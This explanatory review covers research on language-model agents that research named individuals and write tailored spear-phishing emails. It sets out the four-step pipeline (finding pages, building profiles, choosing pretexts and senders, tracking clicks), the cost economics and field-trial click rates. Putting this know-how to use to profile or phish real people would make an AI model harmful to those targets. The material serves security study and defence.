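# Automated reconnaissance on individuals and AI-personalized spear-phishing

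## Spear-phishing, and why tailoring used to limit its scale

Phishing uses deceptive messages to get people to click a link, give up a password or send money. It is a form of social engineering, the practice of getting people to give an attacker access, information or money. In most phishing, an attacker sends the same message to many people. Spear-phishing is tailored to a particular recipient. For most of its history, attackers had to tailor each message by hand, so few people received one. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can now search the web for a named person, summarize the results and write a message tailored to that person. Since 2024, researchers have sent such messages to real recipients under controlled conditions to find out how well they work.

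An invented example helps explain the remaining terms. Nadia Brandt is an archivist in the town of Ellerby. The town's website gives her job, and a local newspaper has reported that she will give a talk on old railway maps in May. A generic phishing message to her might be a notice about an undelivered parcel, identical to one sent to a million other people. A tailored message might come from a supposed member of a map society with a question about the talk. The lure is the message she sees. The pretext is the invented sender and situation that make the lure seem legitimate, in this case the map society and its interest in her subject. *Engineered Persuasion* (Francia, Hansen and colleagues, 2026) describes the pretext as the story behind the message. To invent that story, the attacker first had to gather public information about her, which is called reconnaissance or open-source intelligence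 (OSINT). The result is a target profile, a short summary of the person that the attacker uses to write the lure: archivist, Ellerby, railway maps, talk in May.

*Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three degrees of tailoring: messages with little or no personalization, messages that draw on where a person works or studies, and "hyper-personalized" messages that draw on the person's current projects, particular interests and collaborators. An email to every archivist in Nadia's county would fall in the second group, and the question about her May talk in the third.

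### What a tailored message gains

In *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2018) described the old trade-off between effectiveness and scale. Spear-phishing works better than generic phishing, but it is expensive and impossible to carry out en masse. Generic phishing has a very low success rate but makes money because of its volume.

Jagatic, Johnson and colleagues measured the gain from tailoring in an early field experiment at Indiana University in April 2005, reported in *Social Phishing* (2005). They collected public lists of friends from social network sites, built a database of tens of thousands of relationships, and matched it against the university's address book so that every target was a student there. Then they sent 487 students an email that appeared to come from a friend. A control group of 94 received the same message from an invented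 stranger with a university address. The email linked to a site that asked for the student's university username and password, under a domain name that clearly did not belong to the university. An attempt counted as a success only if the student entered a valid password, which the university's login service checked without the researchers storing it.

In the control group, 15 of 94 students (16%; 95% confidence interval 9–23%) gave a valid password. Among those whose message appeared to come from a friend, 349 of 487 (72%; 68–76%) gave one.

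The 72% and 16% figures count students who entered a password, which is a stricter test than the click-through rate most later trials report, the share of recipients who open the link in a message. The researchers also picked students partly for how much they had disclosed about themselves online, so the 72% describes people who were easy to look up. The control message was not quite generic, since it carried a university sender address and the university's name in the link. Jagatic and colleagues suggest this as a reason why even strangers fooled 16%. A truly generic message might have fooled fewer people.

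The two groups differed only in the apparent sender, so the experiment measured how far people trust a known name. It did not test whether details about the recipient's work or interests add anything. Because of a coding error, another 260 students received a garbled message that addressed them by someone else's name and appeared to come from the students themselves. The attack still succeeded on 139 of them, or 53%.

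The tailoring in this experiment also took little work, because a script did it by copying lists of friends, which are structured records. But Nadia's talk was mentioned in a newspaper article, and in 2005 a person had to read that sentence, decide that it concerned the right Nadia Brandt, and think of a plausible reason to write to her about it.

### What it cost

Herley (2016), a Microsoft researcher, distinguishes scalable from non-scalable attacks in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*. An attack is scalable if reaching twice as many people costs much less than twice as much, or C(2N) ≪ 2·C(N), where C(N) is the cost of attacking N people. It is non-scalable if the cost grows in proportion to the number of people attacked, or C(N) ∝ N. Herley classes generic phishing as scalable and spear-phishing that uses information about the target as non-scalable, while granting that the latter's success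 rate may be much higher.

An attacker who wants money needs the average gain per attack to exceed the average cost, including failed attacks. At one hour of research per person, a million targets would take a million hours, or roughly 500 years of full-time work. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011), another Microsoft report, gives the example of using the name of a customer's dog to get into a bank account. Knowing the name might occasionally work, but finding out the names of a million people's dogs costs far more than the information is worth.

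So an attacker who did research had to choose targets, which is hard. Suppose that a fraction d of the population would be profitable to attack, and that at least a fraction T of attacks must pay off for the attacker to break even. Herley shows that, when d is small, the attacker needs some visible sign that is at least T/d times more common among profitable targets than among everyone else. If one person in 10,000 is profitable and one attack in 20 has to succeed, the sign must be at least 500 times more common among profitable targets, and few signs are that good. In an earlier paper, *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* (2010), Herley had concluded that targeted attackers go after the few people whose value is both high and visible, and ignore nearly everyone else. Nadia Brandt was safe from spear-phishing mainly because an attacker could not expect to make enough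 from her to justify an afternoon of research.

Cisco's *Email Attacks* (2011) estimates the sums involved in one typical campaign of each type. The figures are illustrative, and Cisco sells email security.

| | Mass phishing | Spear-phishing |
|---|---|---|
| Messages sent | 1,000,000 | 1,000 |
| Victims | 8 | 2 |
| Value per victim | $2,000 | $80,000 |
| Cost of campaign | $2,000 | $10,000 |
| Profit | $14,000 | $150,000 |

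The tailored campaign costs $10 per message, compared with a fifth of a cent for the mass campaign. It still looks far more profitable, but only because each victim is worth $80,000. If each were worth $2,000, as in the mass campaign, the same thousand messages would bring in $4,000, for a loss of $6,000. Cisco's term "spearphishing" also covers messages aimed at a group with something in common, such as customers of one bank, so researching each individual would have cost even more.

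### What language models change

Brundage and colleagues expected AI to ease the trade-off. If software took over part of the research and writing, they argued, more people could run such attacks, and attackers could be less selective about their targets and would no longer need to speak their language. An early system called SNAP_R already wrote targeted phishing posts for Twitter. Hazell (2023) reports in *Spear Phishing With Large Language Models* that SNAP_R was six times faster than a human in a small experiment, with a similar click rate, but that it took considerable expertise to build and could write only basic tweets.

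The first effect of current language models is on cost. They can read ordinary prose as well as structured records, and they can write. A model with a web search tool, running in a loop and choosing its own next step, is an agent. It could find the newspaper article about Nadia, judge whether it has enough information, and search again if not. By Herley's definition such an attack is still non-scalable, because each new target needs its own searches and its own email, but the cost per target drops from an hour or more of a skilled person's time to the price of running the model.

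That drop also affects which targets are worth attacking. If the cost of an attack fell a hundredfold and the gain from a victim stayed the same, the attacker in Herley's example would need one success in 2,000 instead of one in 20. The visible sign would then have to be only five times more common among profitable targets than among others, and a job title might be enough. This is the main reason to expect spear-phishing to spread to people who never used to receive it. But the calculation holds only to the extent that research and writing make up the cost. Cheaper lures would not make it easier to turn access into money, which Herley stresses is usually the hard part, since banks reverse fraudulent transfers once they discover them and criminals need go-betweens to move the money out.

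The effect of AI on how well tailored lures work is harder to predict. A model may pick up the wrong Nadia Brandt or an outdated job, and a wrong detail can make a lure less convincing than no detail at all, as the survey by Francia and colleagues found when participants explained which messages had made them suspicious. Models can also remove spelling mistakes and clumsy translation from generic messages, so a tailored lure has to outperform better generic messages than it did in 2005.

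The automated process has four steps. First, the system finds public pages about the person and decides which of them concern the right individual. Second, it condenses these pages into a profile. Third, it uses the profile to choose a pretext and write the message. Fourth, it measures the result, usually by giving each recipient a unique link and recording who opens it, so that the operator learns which pretexts work. The tool that Heiding and colleagues built covers all four steps. The workflow in *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, by Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, has the same steps but follows a fixed sequence with a single web search on the target's email address, whereas an agent would decide how to continue. Either design can run unattended or with a human in the loop who checks or edits the output before it goes out. An error in an early step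 carries through to the later ones. If the newspaper article was about another Nadia Brandt, a fluent message about railway maps will confuse her.

### Hazell's demonstration of 2023

Hazell, then at the Oxford Internet Institute, gave an early demonstration of the middle two steps. GPT-4, then OpenAI's most capable model, wrote a short program to collect the Wikipedia page of every British Member of Parliament elected in 2019. Its predecessor, GPT-3.5, condensed each page into a biography. OpenAI's models then wrote an individual email for each of more than 600 members, using details such as constituency, party and personal interests. The paper includes sample emails from three generations of model. Those from the older models are vague, while the GPT-4 email mentions the member's earlier career and family background. Hazell concedes that parts of the sample emails read as exaggerated or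 contrived.

Hazell puts the cost of an email at less than a cent with GPT-3.5 and a few cents with GPT-4. At two cents each, 600 emails would cost $12. Hazell estimated that a batch of 1,000 would cost $10 and take under two hours with a model from the AI company Anthropic. Designing the process, gathering the background and generating the emails took as little as a few hours, and Hazell had no formal training in cybersecurity.

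None of the emails were sent to a Member of Parliament, so, as Czybik and colleagues point out, the study stayed conceptual and offers no evidence on whether anyone would have been deceived. The choice of targets also made the research easy. Members of Parliament have Wikipedia pages, so there was nothing to search for and little risk of mistaking one person for another, whereas information about an archivist in Ellerby has to be pieced together from scattered mentions. Politicians are also the kind of prominent target that had always been worth an attacker's research. Hazell argued from cost that cheap tailoring would bring a much wider group within reach, but the demonstration did not test this.

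Other work from these years had the same gap. Some of the earlier studies listed by Czybik and colleagues sent machine-written phishing to large groups, in one case 36,699 people, but used the same text for many recipients. Four, including Hazell's, tailored messages to individuals but did not send them to those people. The list omits the 101-person trial by Heiding and colleagues, which tested tailored messages on their recipients and compared them with messages written by human experts.

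Trials on people therefore had to test whether recipients click on a lure that a model has researched and written, and whether they click on it as often as on one from a skilled human. The first test needs a generic message for comparison, since some people will click on almost anything. The second needs a human-written lure sent to similar people at the same time. Attackers may not need a model to match a skilled human, because a lure that costs a few cents to send can be better value even if it works half as often.

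## How an agent builds a profile of a named person

An agent researching Nadia Brandt starts with what the operator already knows, such as her name or work email address. The quality of the profile depends heavily on those facts and on how much other information about her is available.

### Two published designs

*Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2026) is the journal version of the study that introduced the three degrees of tailoring. The researchers gave their tool a person's name, affiliation and field (for example, a computer science student at a particular university), which participants had supplied when they signed up. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, then searched the web and read pages until it had enough good material, which usually took two to five sources. Most were social media, personal websites and workplace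 pages. The tool then produced a written profile of the person.

Czybik and colleagues' system searches only once, using just a work email address, and keeps the first five results, a number they chose after a test with 100 addresses. Llama 3.2, a small open model, extracted the text about the address's owner from each page, and a larger one, a version of DeepSeek-R1, condensed the extracts into a profile. The system could not log in to websites or read pages that build their text with scripts, so it missed much of LinkedIn and Facebook. In a small side trial with consenting participants, ChatGPT wrote better profiles than these local models.

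The two studies also measured different things. Heiding and colleagues graded each profile themselves, without asking the participants. They judged 88% correct and sufficient, while 8% concerned the right person but held little useful information and 4% described somebody else. Their trial included 51 AI-written emails, so the 4% represents at most two people. With two errors in 51, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate is about 1% to 13%.

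Czybik and colleagues found public information linked to the email addresses of 4,010 of a German university's 7,741 employees, or 51.8%. Many of the resulting profiles were thin, and about a third had 476 tokens (roughly 350 English words) or fewer. Length also overstates how much information a profile contains, because a model can fill a paragraph from little information.

### Why the starting facts matter

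A name alone is a poor search term. Suppose an agent is looking for Nadia Brandt, an archivist who works in Ellerby, and 20 other women with her name appear online. If one person in 500 is an archivist, the chance that at least one of the 20 is also an archivist is 1 − (499/500)²⁰, or about 4%. Knowing her occupation therefore lets the agent reject nearly all the pages about her namesakes, and knowing where she works lets it reject almost all the rest. Heiding and colleagues report that, with their own tool, affiliation and field made it easy to identify the correct person, even for participants with common names.

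An email address identifies a person more precisely than a name does, but searching for it finds fewer pages. The Ellerby staff directory probably lists Nadia's address, but the newspaper article about her talk, which is more useful for a pretext, probably doesn't. Czybik and colleagues searched by address and gave more weight to pages that contained it. For results that didn't, they relied on the model to work out which person on the page was meant.

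So Heiding and colleagues' agent had an easier task. It started with three facts about each person and could keep searching if the first pages were poor. An attacker who copies a staff directory with names and job titles is in a position closer to the agent's, while one who buys a list of addresses is closer to the situation Czybik and colleagues studied.

### An employer with 1,000 staff

For an employer with 1,000 people, a search on each work address would find information on 518 of them at the coverage that Czybik and colleagues measured. At the accuracy that Heiding and colleagues measured, an agent that researched all 1,000 would return 880 good profiles, 80 thin ones, and 40 that describe the wrong person.

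Nobody has tested the two steps together, so multiplying their rates, which gives 456 good profiles, 41 thin ones and 21 about the wrong person per 1,000 people, does not produce a reliable estimate. The 88% comes from volunteers around universities whose affiliation and field the agent already knew, and it would probably be lower for an agent that had only an address. The 51.8% would probably be higher for an agent that could search by name and employer, because it would also find pages that never mention the address. The studies also used different models, with GPT-4o doing the research in one and much smaller models in the other.

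Both studies also took place at universities, which list their researchers along with their subjects and publications. A supermarket chain has no reason to list its cashiers this way. Coverage at most other employers is likely to be lower than 51.8%, though neither study tested this.

### Contact details and social media

An attacker may start with even less than an address. In *When LLMs Go Online*, Kim, Song and colleagues (2024) gave agents only a university's name and asked them to list its computer science professors with each one's email address, phone number, office address and personal web page. They tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash on ten leading universities, then looked for the students in the research groups of 50 of the professors.

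Up to 95.9% of the personal details the agents returned were correct, and the most productive agent collected about 536 correct items. Phone numbers and office addresses were harder to get. A model without web access often failed on them. An agent that could read only search results also often failed, because the excerpts Google returns often mix the details of several professors. Agents that could open the pages did better.

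The scoring was lenient, however. The researchers made each request for contact details five times and counted a success if any of the five answers matched what was online. A model that gave the right phone number only 45% of the time, independently on each try, would score 95%. Real attempts are not fully independent, so the extra tries would raise the score by less than that. An attacker also could not tell which of five different phone numbers was the right one.

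Kim and colleagues published the peer-reviewed version of their study at the USENIX Security Symposium in 2025. In a further experiment, their agents started from an email address, found information about its owner and wrote a phishing email. In a user study, 60 people assessed such emails. Kim and colleagues give the main result as 46.67%, but they describe this figure in one place as the share of participants who clicked the link and in another as the increase in click rate. This inconsistency makes the result hard to compare with trials that sent messages to people's real inboxes.

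Social media can add details of a person's life outside work to the job information on staff pages. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (Pourabbas Vafa, Saha Roy and Nilizadeh, 2026) examines how much of this material an attacker would need. The study drew 200 public Instagram accounts at random from a pool of 10,000 and collected up to 20 recent posts from each, for a total of 3,268 posts. GPT-4o described the pictures and extracted the captions.

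Pourabbas Vafa and colleagues measured how much each further post added, using entropy, a statistic for how varied a text is. If a share pᵢ of the text consists of the word i, the entropy is H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ. Dividing H by log₂ N, the maximum for a text with N different words, gives a score between 0 and 1 that can be compared between long and short posts. The score rose steeply over the first three posts and levelled off after the fifth. By the tenth, another post added less than 0.01. They conclude that an attacker needs only 10 to 15 posts per person.

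That conclusion fits entropy better than the other measure, the number of new names of people, places, organizations and so on in each post. That number never levelled off but averaged about 0.6 per post, so posts 11 to 20 would add around six new names. The mix of name types did stabilize between the eighth and twelfth posts, with people and organizations making up most of the names. Entropy also doesn't measure how useful a post is to an attacker. A fifteenth post announcing a wedding next week would hardly change the score, though an attacker would value it more than the previous fourteen.

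The study began with the accounts, so it did not test whether an agent with only a person's name could find the right one. That could be the harder part for Nadia Brandt, who may post under a nickname or keep her account private.

### Stronger agents and human researchers

GPT-4o was a leading model in 2024, and newer agents can search for longer. *Profiling for Pennies* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested a search agent that builds a list of facts about a person and revises it as new evidence comes in. The agent ran on different models, all from 2024 or 2025. The targets were 30 consenting researchers, all first authors at a computer science conference. The agent received only each person's name and main affiliation. Human reviewers checked every fact, and human experts did the same research for comparison.

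| Researcher | Facts per person | Correct | Wrong facts per person | Time per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 15.4 | 100% | 0 | 18 min |
| Agent with Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95.9 | 93% | about 7 | 21 min |
| Agent with GPT-4o | 70.3 | 92% | about 5 | 5 min |
| Agent with GPT-4.1 | 100.7 | 79% | about 21 | 14 min |
| GPT-4o with ordinary web search and reasoning | 9.2 | 92% | about 1 | 5 min |
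| GPT-4o without web search | 3.7 | 0% | about 4 | 4 sec |

The agents found about five to seven times as many facts as the experts, for under $3 per person with Gemini 2.5 Pro. They also returned several false facts per person, while the experts returned none. A profile with 89 true facts and seven false ones could still pass as correct and sufficient on Heiding and colleagues' scale, so the 88% of profiles that passed is not comparable with the 93% of facts that were true.

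The last row shows how much the agent depends on search. Without it, GPT-4o gave nearly four facts per person, all of them wrong. Among the commercial products with search tools that Chen and colleagues tried, accuracy still ranged from under 1% to 92%.

Chen and colleagues chose academics partly because they are easy to research. They then repeated the test with GPT-4.1 on 30 volunteers of varied ages and occupations, who checked the facts about themselves. The agent found about 68 facts per person, and the volunteers confirmed 92% of them, a higher score than the same model had achieved with the academics. Different people did the checking, which may explain some of the difference. Only 70% of the web addresses the agent cited were right, so it often gave the wrong source for a true fact.

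The agent inferred some facts that had never been published directly. Using only posts about cafes and restaurants, it worked out one volunteer's weekly commute between two cities, the location of the family home and rough income. The volunteer confirmed that these were accurate.

Estimates of how long a person needs for the same work vary a lot. In the study by Heiding and colleagues, two of the researchers stood in for experienced attackers and tried to gather as much as their tool usually did. They averaged 23 minutes and 27 seconds per person, but researched only four people. The experts in the study by Chen and colleagues took about 18 minutes for each academic. Czybik and colleagues limited their human researcher to five minutes per person, so their figure doesn't show how long good research takes.

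For the employer with 1,000 staff, the 23-minute figure comes to 391 hours and the 18-minute figure to 304 hours, or seven to ten working weeks. An operator who lets an agent do the research and only checks the results needs far less time. In the human-in-the-loop part of their trial, Heiding and colleagues spent an average of 65 seconds per message checking and correcting the research, which would be 18 hours for 1,000 people. They had to correct the research for only 8% of the emails, and they never saw a need to add anything when the agent had found the right person.

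### Where profiles go wrong

Shared names cause the most serious errors because they can make the whole profile wrong. Besides the 4% in the trial by Heiding and colleagues, Czybik and colleagues noticed profiles that blended people with similar names. A blend is harder to catch than a complete mix-up. If a profile gives Nadia's correct job and a namesake's hobby, someone who checks only the employer and town will find that they match and accept the profile.

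Stale pages are harder to measure. Czybik and colleagues could confirm delivery for 89.5% of their emails, so up to about one in ten addresses may have been out of use. A dead address does the attacker little harm. But if Nadia moved to another archive last year and her old staff page is still up, the message will arrive and refer to a job she no longer has. Heiding and colleagues did not grade outdated information separately, so their 88% doesn't show how often this happens. Chen and colleagues point out that web archives and mirrored pages can keep old versions available after the original has changed or disappeared.

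Models also invent details. Czybik and colleagues read every email before sending it and removed four for inappropriate content, which they suspected the models had made up. Pourabbas Vafa and colleagues found much more invention when they compared profiles with the emails written from them. A profile contained eight or nine names of people, places or organizations on average, while an email contained between 17 and 50, most of them fabricated. Only one or two details in an email came from the person's posts. Some invention is intended, since every pretext is made up, but inventing something about the recipient is an error because the recipient can tell it is false.

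The figures from Chen and colleagues give a rough estimate of how often such errors would reach a lure. If a message uses two facts picked at random from the profile, both will be true 87% of the time with Gemini 2.5 Pro (0.93 × 0.93) and 63% of the time with GPT-4.1. That assumes errors are spread evenly, and with GPT-4.1 they were not. Only a fifth of its facts were correct in one of the 17 categories, while more than 95% were correct in several others. An attacker who used only the reliable categories would do better than 63%.

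Some people have no information online for an agent to find. In the university study, this was true of nearly half the staff, who received only generic messages. People who stay off social media can still be profiled, because employers, clubs and newspapers publish information too. In the study by Chen and colleagues, three quarters of the volunteers discovered that information about them was online without their consent. Language may also affect what an agent finds. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (2026), a survey of the field, found that no automated collection study of one common type had tested sources in languages other than English. Czybik and colleagues worked at a German university, so some of the pages in their study were presumably in German, but they did not report results by language.

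People who write only under a pseudonym may also seem to have no public trace, since a search for their name finds nothing. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026) reports that agents with web search can start from an anonymous profile and identify the person behind it. The researchers tested this on profiles under real names, removing links, usernames and other direct identifiers but leaving in details such as institutions, interests and the names of acquaintances. Someone careful to stay anonymous would probably reveal less.

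## How a profile becomes a message, and when personal detail helps

Once a system has a profile of Nadia Brandt, it has to choose a plausible sender, a topic that suits her and personal details to mention. These choices constrain each other. A map society would have a reason to ask about her talk on railway maps, but a message from it that mentioned her pension would look odd.

Czybik and colleagues started with the sender. They drew up a fixed list of invented senders for five kinds of university correspondence, including conference invitations and training courses, and a model picked the best match for each profile. The topic was based on the sender and the profile, and Phi-4, a small open model, wrote the email. The categories were broad enough to suit administrators and technicians as well as researchers, but most of the emails were about academic subjects. An attacker writing to hospital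 staff would need a different list.

In *PiMRef*, Liu, Teoh and colleagues (2025) tested email filters with SpearMail, a set of emails that a model wrote from the public profiles of 681 researchers in ORCID, a registry where researchers list their work. For each person, the model suggested six likely interests. For each interest, it suggested five activities, such as an internship, each with an organization that might offer it. It then wrote an invitation in the organization's name for each of the 30 combinations. Nobody sent the emails.

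On Heiding and colleagues' three-degree scale, a message that uses only Nadia's job is second-degree, and one that uses her talk or a coworker's name is third-degree. They note that most earlier studies did not go beyond the second degree.

In their own trial, the degree of personalization varied with the writer. The human experts wrote one email for all 25 people in their group, an invitation to join a research project, so it was second-degree. The AI system wrote a different email for each recipient and aimed for the third degree. Even the control message mentioned a research seminar. A difference in clicks between the groups could therefore come from the writer, the amount of personal detail or both.

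### How much of the profile reaches the message

A system can have a lot of information about Nadia and still write her a vague email. In SpearMail, 98% of the emails mentioned the recipient's research area and 54% mentioned at least one of the recipient's publications. On Heiding and colleagues' scale, nearly all of them reached the second degree and about half clearly reached the third. ORCID profiles make these details easy to include because they list a person's affiliation and publications in a structured form. The 98% figure was to be expected, because the model built every email around an interest taken from the profile.

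The model was less reliable at choosing senders. A checking step discarded 5,758 of the 20,430 drafts (28%) because the organization named as the sender did not exist. Without that step, recipients could have recognized these emails as fake by looking up the sender.

Emails generated from social media profiles followed their source less closely. In the Instagram study by Pourabbas Vafa and colleagues, the one or two real details in each email made up only 2% to 12% of the names in it. This was partly by design, since each email combined one manipulation strategy with one kind of context, such as a location or an event. The model filled in the rest from its general knowledge.

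This did not lower the emails' scores much. Other language models, which could see the posts, rated between 87% and 98% of the emails as relevant to the person, depending on which model had written them. The rating was yes or no, so one correct location could be enough for an email to count as relevant.

Human readers were also fairly trusting of the AI-written emails. Seventy people in the US each rated three phishing emails and two ordinary ones for suspiciousness from 1 to 5. Half saw AI-written phishing emails from the study, and the other half saw real ones that people had reported to an anti-phishing organization. The AI-written emails averaged 2.75 and the real phishing emails 4.44. The AI-written emails even scored lower than the ordinary emails rated by the same people, which averaged 3.11.

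But the readers were rating emails written for somebody else, so they could not notice when an event or an acquaintance was invented. The real recipient often could, just as Nadia would know whether Ellerby has a map society. The scores show that the emails read well, but they may overstate how well the emails would work on the people they describe. All five models that wrote the emails dated from 2023 or 2024.

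### Rich profiles and fewer clicks

Czybik and colleagues sent their emails to the people they had profiled, and expected longer profiles to produce more convincing messages. They split the university staff who had information online into three roughly equal groups by profile length. Most received a personalized email, but 200 randomly chosen people in each group received one of two generic emails instead. The table combines the results for the two generic emails and counts only emails that arrived.

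| Profile | Length in tokens | Clicked personalized email | Clicked generic email |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thin | up to 476 | 136 of 1,073 (12.7%) | 10 of 183 (5.5%) |
| Medium | 477–656 | 128 of 1,062 (12.1%) | 12 of 181 (6.6%) |
| Rich | over 656 | 66 of 1,042 (6.3%) | 10 of 183 (5.5%) |

People with rich profiles clicked on personalized emails about half as often as people with thin profiles. Personalization more than doubled the click rate for people with thin profiles but added less than one percentage point for those with rich profiles.

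Czybik and colleagues attribute the drop to how the models handled long inputs. A model given little material repeats the few facts it has, while one given a lot paraphrases and focuses less on the person, so the email becomes less specific. They support this explanation with three measures of the text.

*Word overlap* compares the material extracted from web pages with the profile written from it. The researchers calculated the cosine similarity of the two texts' word counts, Σ aᵢbᵢ / (√Σ aᵢ² · √Σ bᵢ²), where aᵢ and bᵢ are the counts of word i in each text. The result is 0 if the texts have no words in common and 1 if they use the same words in the same proportions. The 60th percentile, the score that 60% of a group's profiles did not exceed, was 0.40 for thin profiles, 0.28 for medium ones and 0.20 for rich ones. The score fell as profiles grew, but it fell more between thin and medium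 profiles, where the click rate hardly changed, than between medium and rich ones.

*Retention* is the share of a profile's tokens that reappear in the email. Median retention was almost the same for thin and medium profiles (0.18) as for rich ones (0.17). Rich profiles are longer, so their emails reused more text, with a median of at least 111 tokens (0.17 × 656) compared with at most 86 for thin profiles (0.18 × 476). Many of these tokens are probably common words, so the count is a poor guide to the number of personal facts, but it gives no evidence that rich profiles led to less personal emails.

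*Topical coherence* compares the 15 most frequent words in the profile with the 15 most frequent in the email, leaving out words such as "the". The score is the Jaccard similarity, which is the number of words the lists share divided by the number of distinct words across both. With 15 words in each list, a score of 0.1 or less means that they share at most two. Scores were this low for 65% of emails based on thin profiles, 62% of those based on medium ones and 70% of those based on rich ones.

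These differences are too small to explain the drop in clicks. Even if nobody ever clicked on an email with a score of 0.1 or less, all the clicks would come from the other 35% of emails in the thin group and the other 30% in the rich group. If those emails worked equally well in both groups, the click rate would fall from 12.7% in the thin group to 10.9% in the rich group (12.7 × 30/35). Starting from the medium group, the same calculation gives 9.6%. The rich group's actual rate was 6.3%, so drift of this kind would account for less than half of the drop.

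Counting words may miss drift that a reader would notice, such as an email that mentions the right subject but describes it incorrectly. Czybik and colleagues also could not check whether people were more likely to ignore the emails that drifted, because the university's staff council had insisted that clicks stay anonymous.

The other possible explanation is that people with a lot of information online are warier. Many of them are probably established researchers, who receive more unsolicited email than most colleagues. In two phishing exercises at the same university in 2024, researchers clicked less often (5.3%) than other staff (7.0%), although the two groups received different messages.

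If people with rich profiles were half as likely to click on any email, their click rate for generic emails should have been about 3%, half the 6.0% of the other two groups combined. It was 5.5%, the same as for people with thin profiles. This is only weak evidence against the idea that people with rich profiles are warier in general, because it rests on 10 clicks and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 3% to 10%. Czybik and colleagues also found no significant difference between the groups on the generic emails (p = 0.59).

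A narrower wariness, of conference invitations and similar emails, would fit the results better. The generic emails were a password reset and a survey about communication at the university, while the personalized ones were mostly about conferences, seminars and collaborations. A professor who deletes dubious conference invitations every week might recognize a fake one and still click on a staff survey. No group received generic conference invitations, so the trial cannot separate this explanation from drift.

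### Four levels of workplace detail

Francia and colleagues showed every participant emails at every level of personal detail, which avoided comparing different people. They recruited 180 working adults in the US through Prolific, a website for finding study participants. Each participant supplied their name, workplace, job title, responsibilities, a coworker's first name and a short description of a project the two shared. GPT-4o used these details to write eight emails per person, two at each of four levels, with each level adding to the one before. The model failed to return four emails, which left 1,436 ratings.

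Participants rated how convincing each email was from 0 to 100. They then chose whether they would open the link, investigate, delete the email or report it.

| Level | Details available to the model | Average rating | Would open the link |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Workplace | 56.6 | 31.9% |
| 2 | Also name and job title | 59.5 | 36.4% |
| 3 | Also responsibilities | 60.7 | 36.3% |
| 4 | Also coworker and shared project | 64.3 | 43.0% |

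Francia and colleagues fitted a straight line through the levels and estimated that each additional level made an email 2.40 points more convincing (95% confidence interval 1.29–3.51). Each additional level also raised the odds that a participant would choose to open the link by 28% (13–46%).

Odds are the probability of an event divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, so a 28% increase in odds is a smaller increase in probability. Suppose Nadia had a 20% chance of saying she would open the Level 1 email. Her odds would be 0.20/0.80 = 0.25. At Level 2 they would be 0.25 × 1.28 = 0.32, a probability of 0.32/1.32, or 24%. At Level 3 her odds would be 0.41 and her probability 29%, and at Level 4, 0.52 and 34%. The three steps multiply her odds by 1.28³, or about 2.1, but her probability by 1.7.

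This calculation applies to one person. Across the whole group, the share who would open the link rose from 31.9% to 43.0%, which multiplies the odds by 1.6. The increase in odds is smaller for the group because people differ in how readily they click. Those who would open almost everything or almost nothing barely change their answers when an email contains more detail, which lowers the average change.

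The straight line also doesn't show how unevenly the odds rose. Compared with Level 1, they were 1.41 times as high at Level 2 (0.94–2.11) and 1.39 times as high at Level 3 (0.92–2.08). Both intervals include no change, so a name, a job title and a list of duties gave the attacker little measurable advantage. Only Level 4 was clearly different, at 2.29 times (1.52–3.43). Level 4 adds the coworker and project that make a message third-degree on Heiding and colleagues' scale, while Levels 1 to 3 are second-degree.

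Mentioning the coworker may have mattered most. GPT-4o chose the sender of each email, and in 300 of the 358 emails at Level 4 it chose a named person who mentioned the coworker. None of the emails pretended to come from the coworker. Participants said they would open 47.3% of those 300. The other 58 came from a department or from a named person who did not mention the coworker. Working back from the published percentages, participants said they would open only about 12 of these (21%), a smaller share than at Level 1. The sample is small, and the researchers classified the senders afterwards instead of assigning them at random, so this is only a lead for a further experiment.

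More detail also changed what people did when they did not open the link. At every level, about half of them chose to investigate. But the share who reported the email fell from 37% at Level 1 to 28% at Level 4, and the share who deleted it rose from 14% to 20%. As a share of all answers, reports fell from about 25% to 16%. This matters to employers because deleting an email does not warn anyone else.

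None of these percentages is a click-through rate. The participants knew that every email was simulated phishing, which probably made them more suspicious than they would be at work. But they had to read every email and had nothing to lose by choosing the link, which may have raised the figures. The survey contained no genuine emails, so it did not test whether people can tell them from phishing. These conditions were the same at all four levels, so the comparison between levels is more trustworthy than the percentages themselves.

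The participants had also supplied the details themselves, so the facts were correct. An attacker would have to find out who Nadia's coworkers are and what they are working on together, and much of that is not public.

GPT-4o's emails sometimes raised suspicion even when the facts they drew on were correct. When asked to explain their highest and lowest ratings, participants made 329 comments about personal details, and in 109 of them (33%) the details were a reason for doubt. One email asked for lesson plans from someone whose job doesn't involve them, and another mentioned an events team at a workplace that doesn't have one. The model had a correct job title or employer but guessed wrongly about what the job involved or how the workplace was organized.

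The use of email raised suspicion more consistently. Of 62 comments about it, 58 were negative, often because participants would have expected such a message by phone or on Microsoft Teams. The email's request was the reason for doubt in 123 of 161 comments, and requests to verify a password were a common example. Flattery and stock phrases also put people off. Comments on urgency were almost evenly split, with 43 positive and 39 negative.

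This survey and the university trial by Czybik and colleagues seem to disagree about whether more detail helps, but they tested different amounts of detail. At Level 4, GPT-4o received seven short items about each person, which would have counted as a thin profile in the trial. The trial also found that personalization worked well with such profiles. Both results fit the view that a few correct facts relevant to the recipient's work help, and that small models make poor use of additional detail. Testing this would take a trial that randomly gave people with rich profiles emails written from either a short or a full version of their profile, and nobody has run one.

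### A press report on AI against human writers

News coverage of the survey appears to have confused it with another study. *AI is making spear phishing scams more successful, BYU research finds*, published in September 2026 by the Utah news site KSL, reports that AI-generated messages fooled people about 28% of the time and human-written ones 21%. It also says that AI matched or outperformed humans in 80% of cases, and that people could tell whether AI or a human had written a message only 52% of the time. None of these figures can come from the survey of 180 workers, because GPT-4o wrote every email in it.

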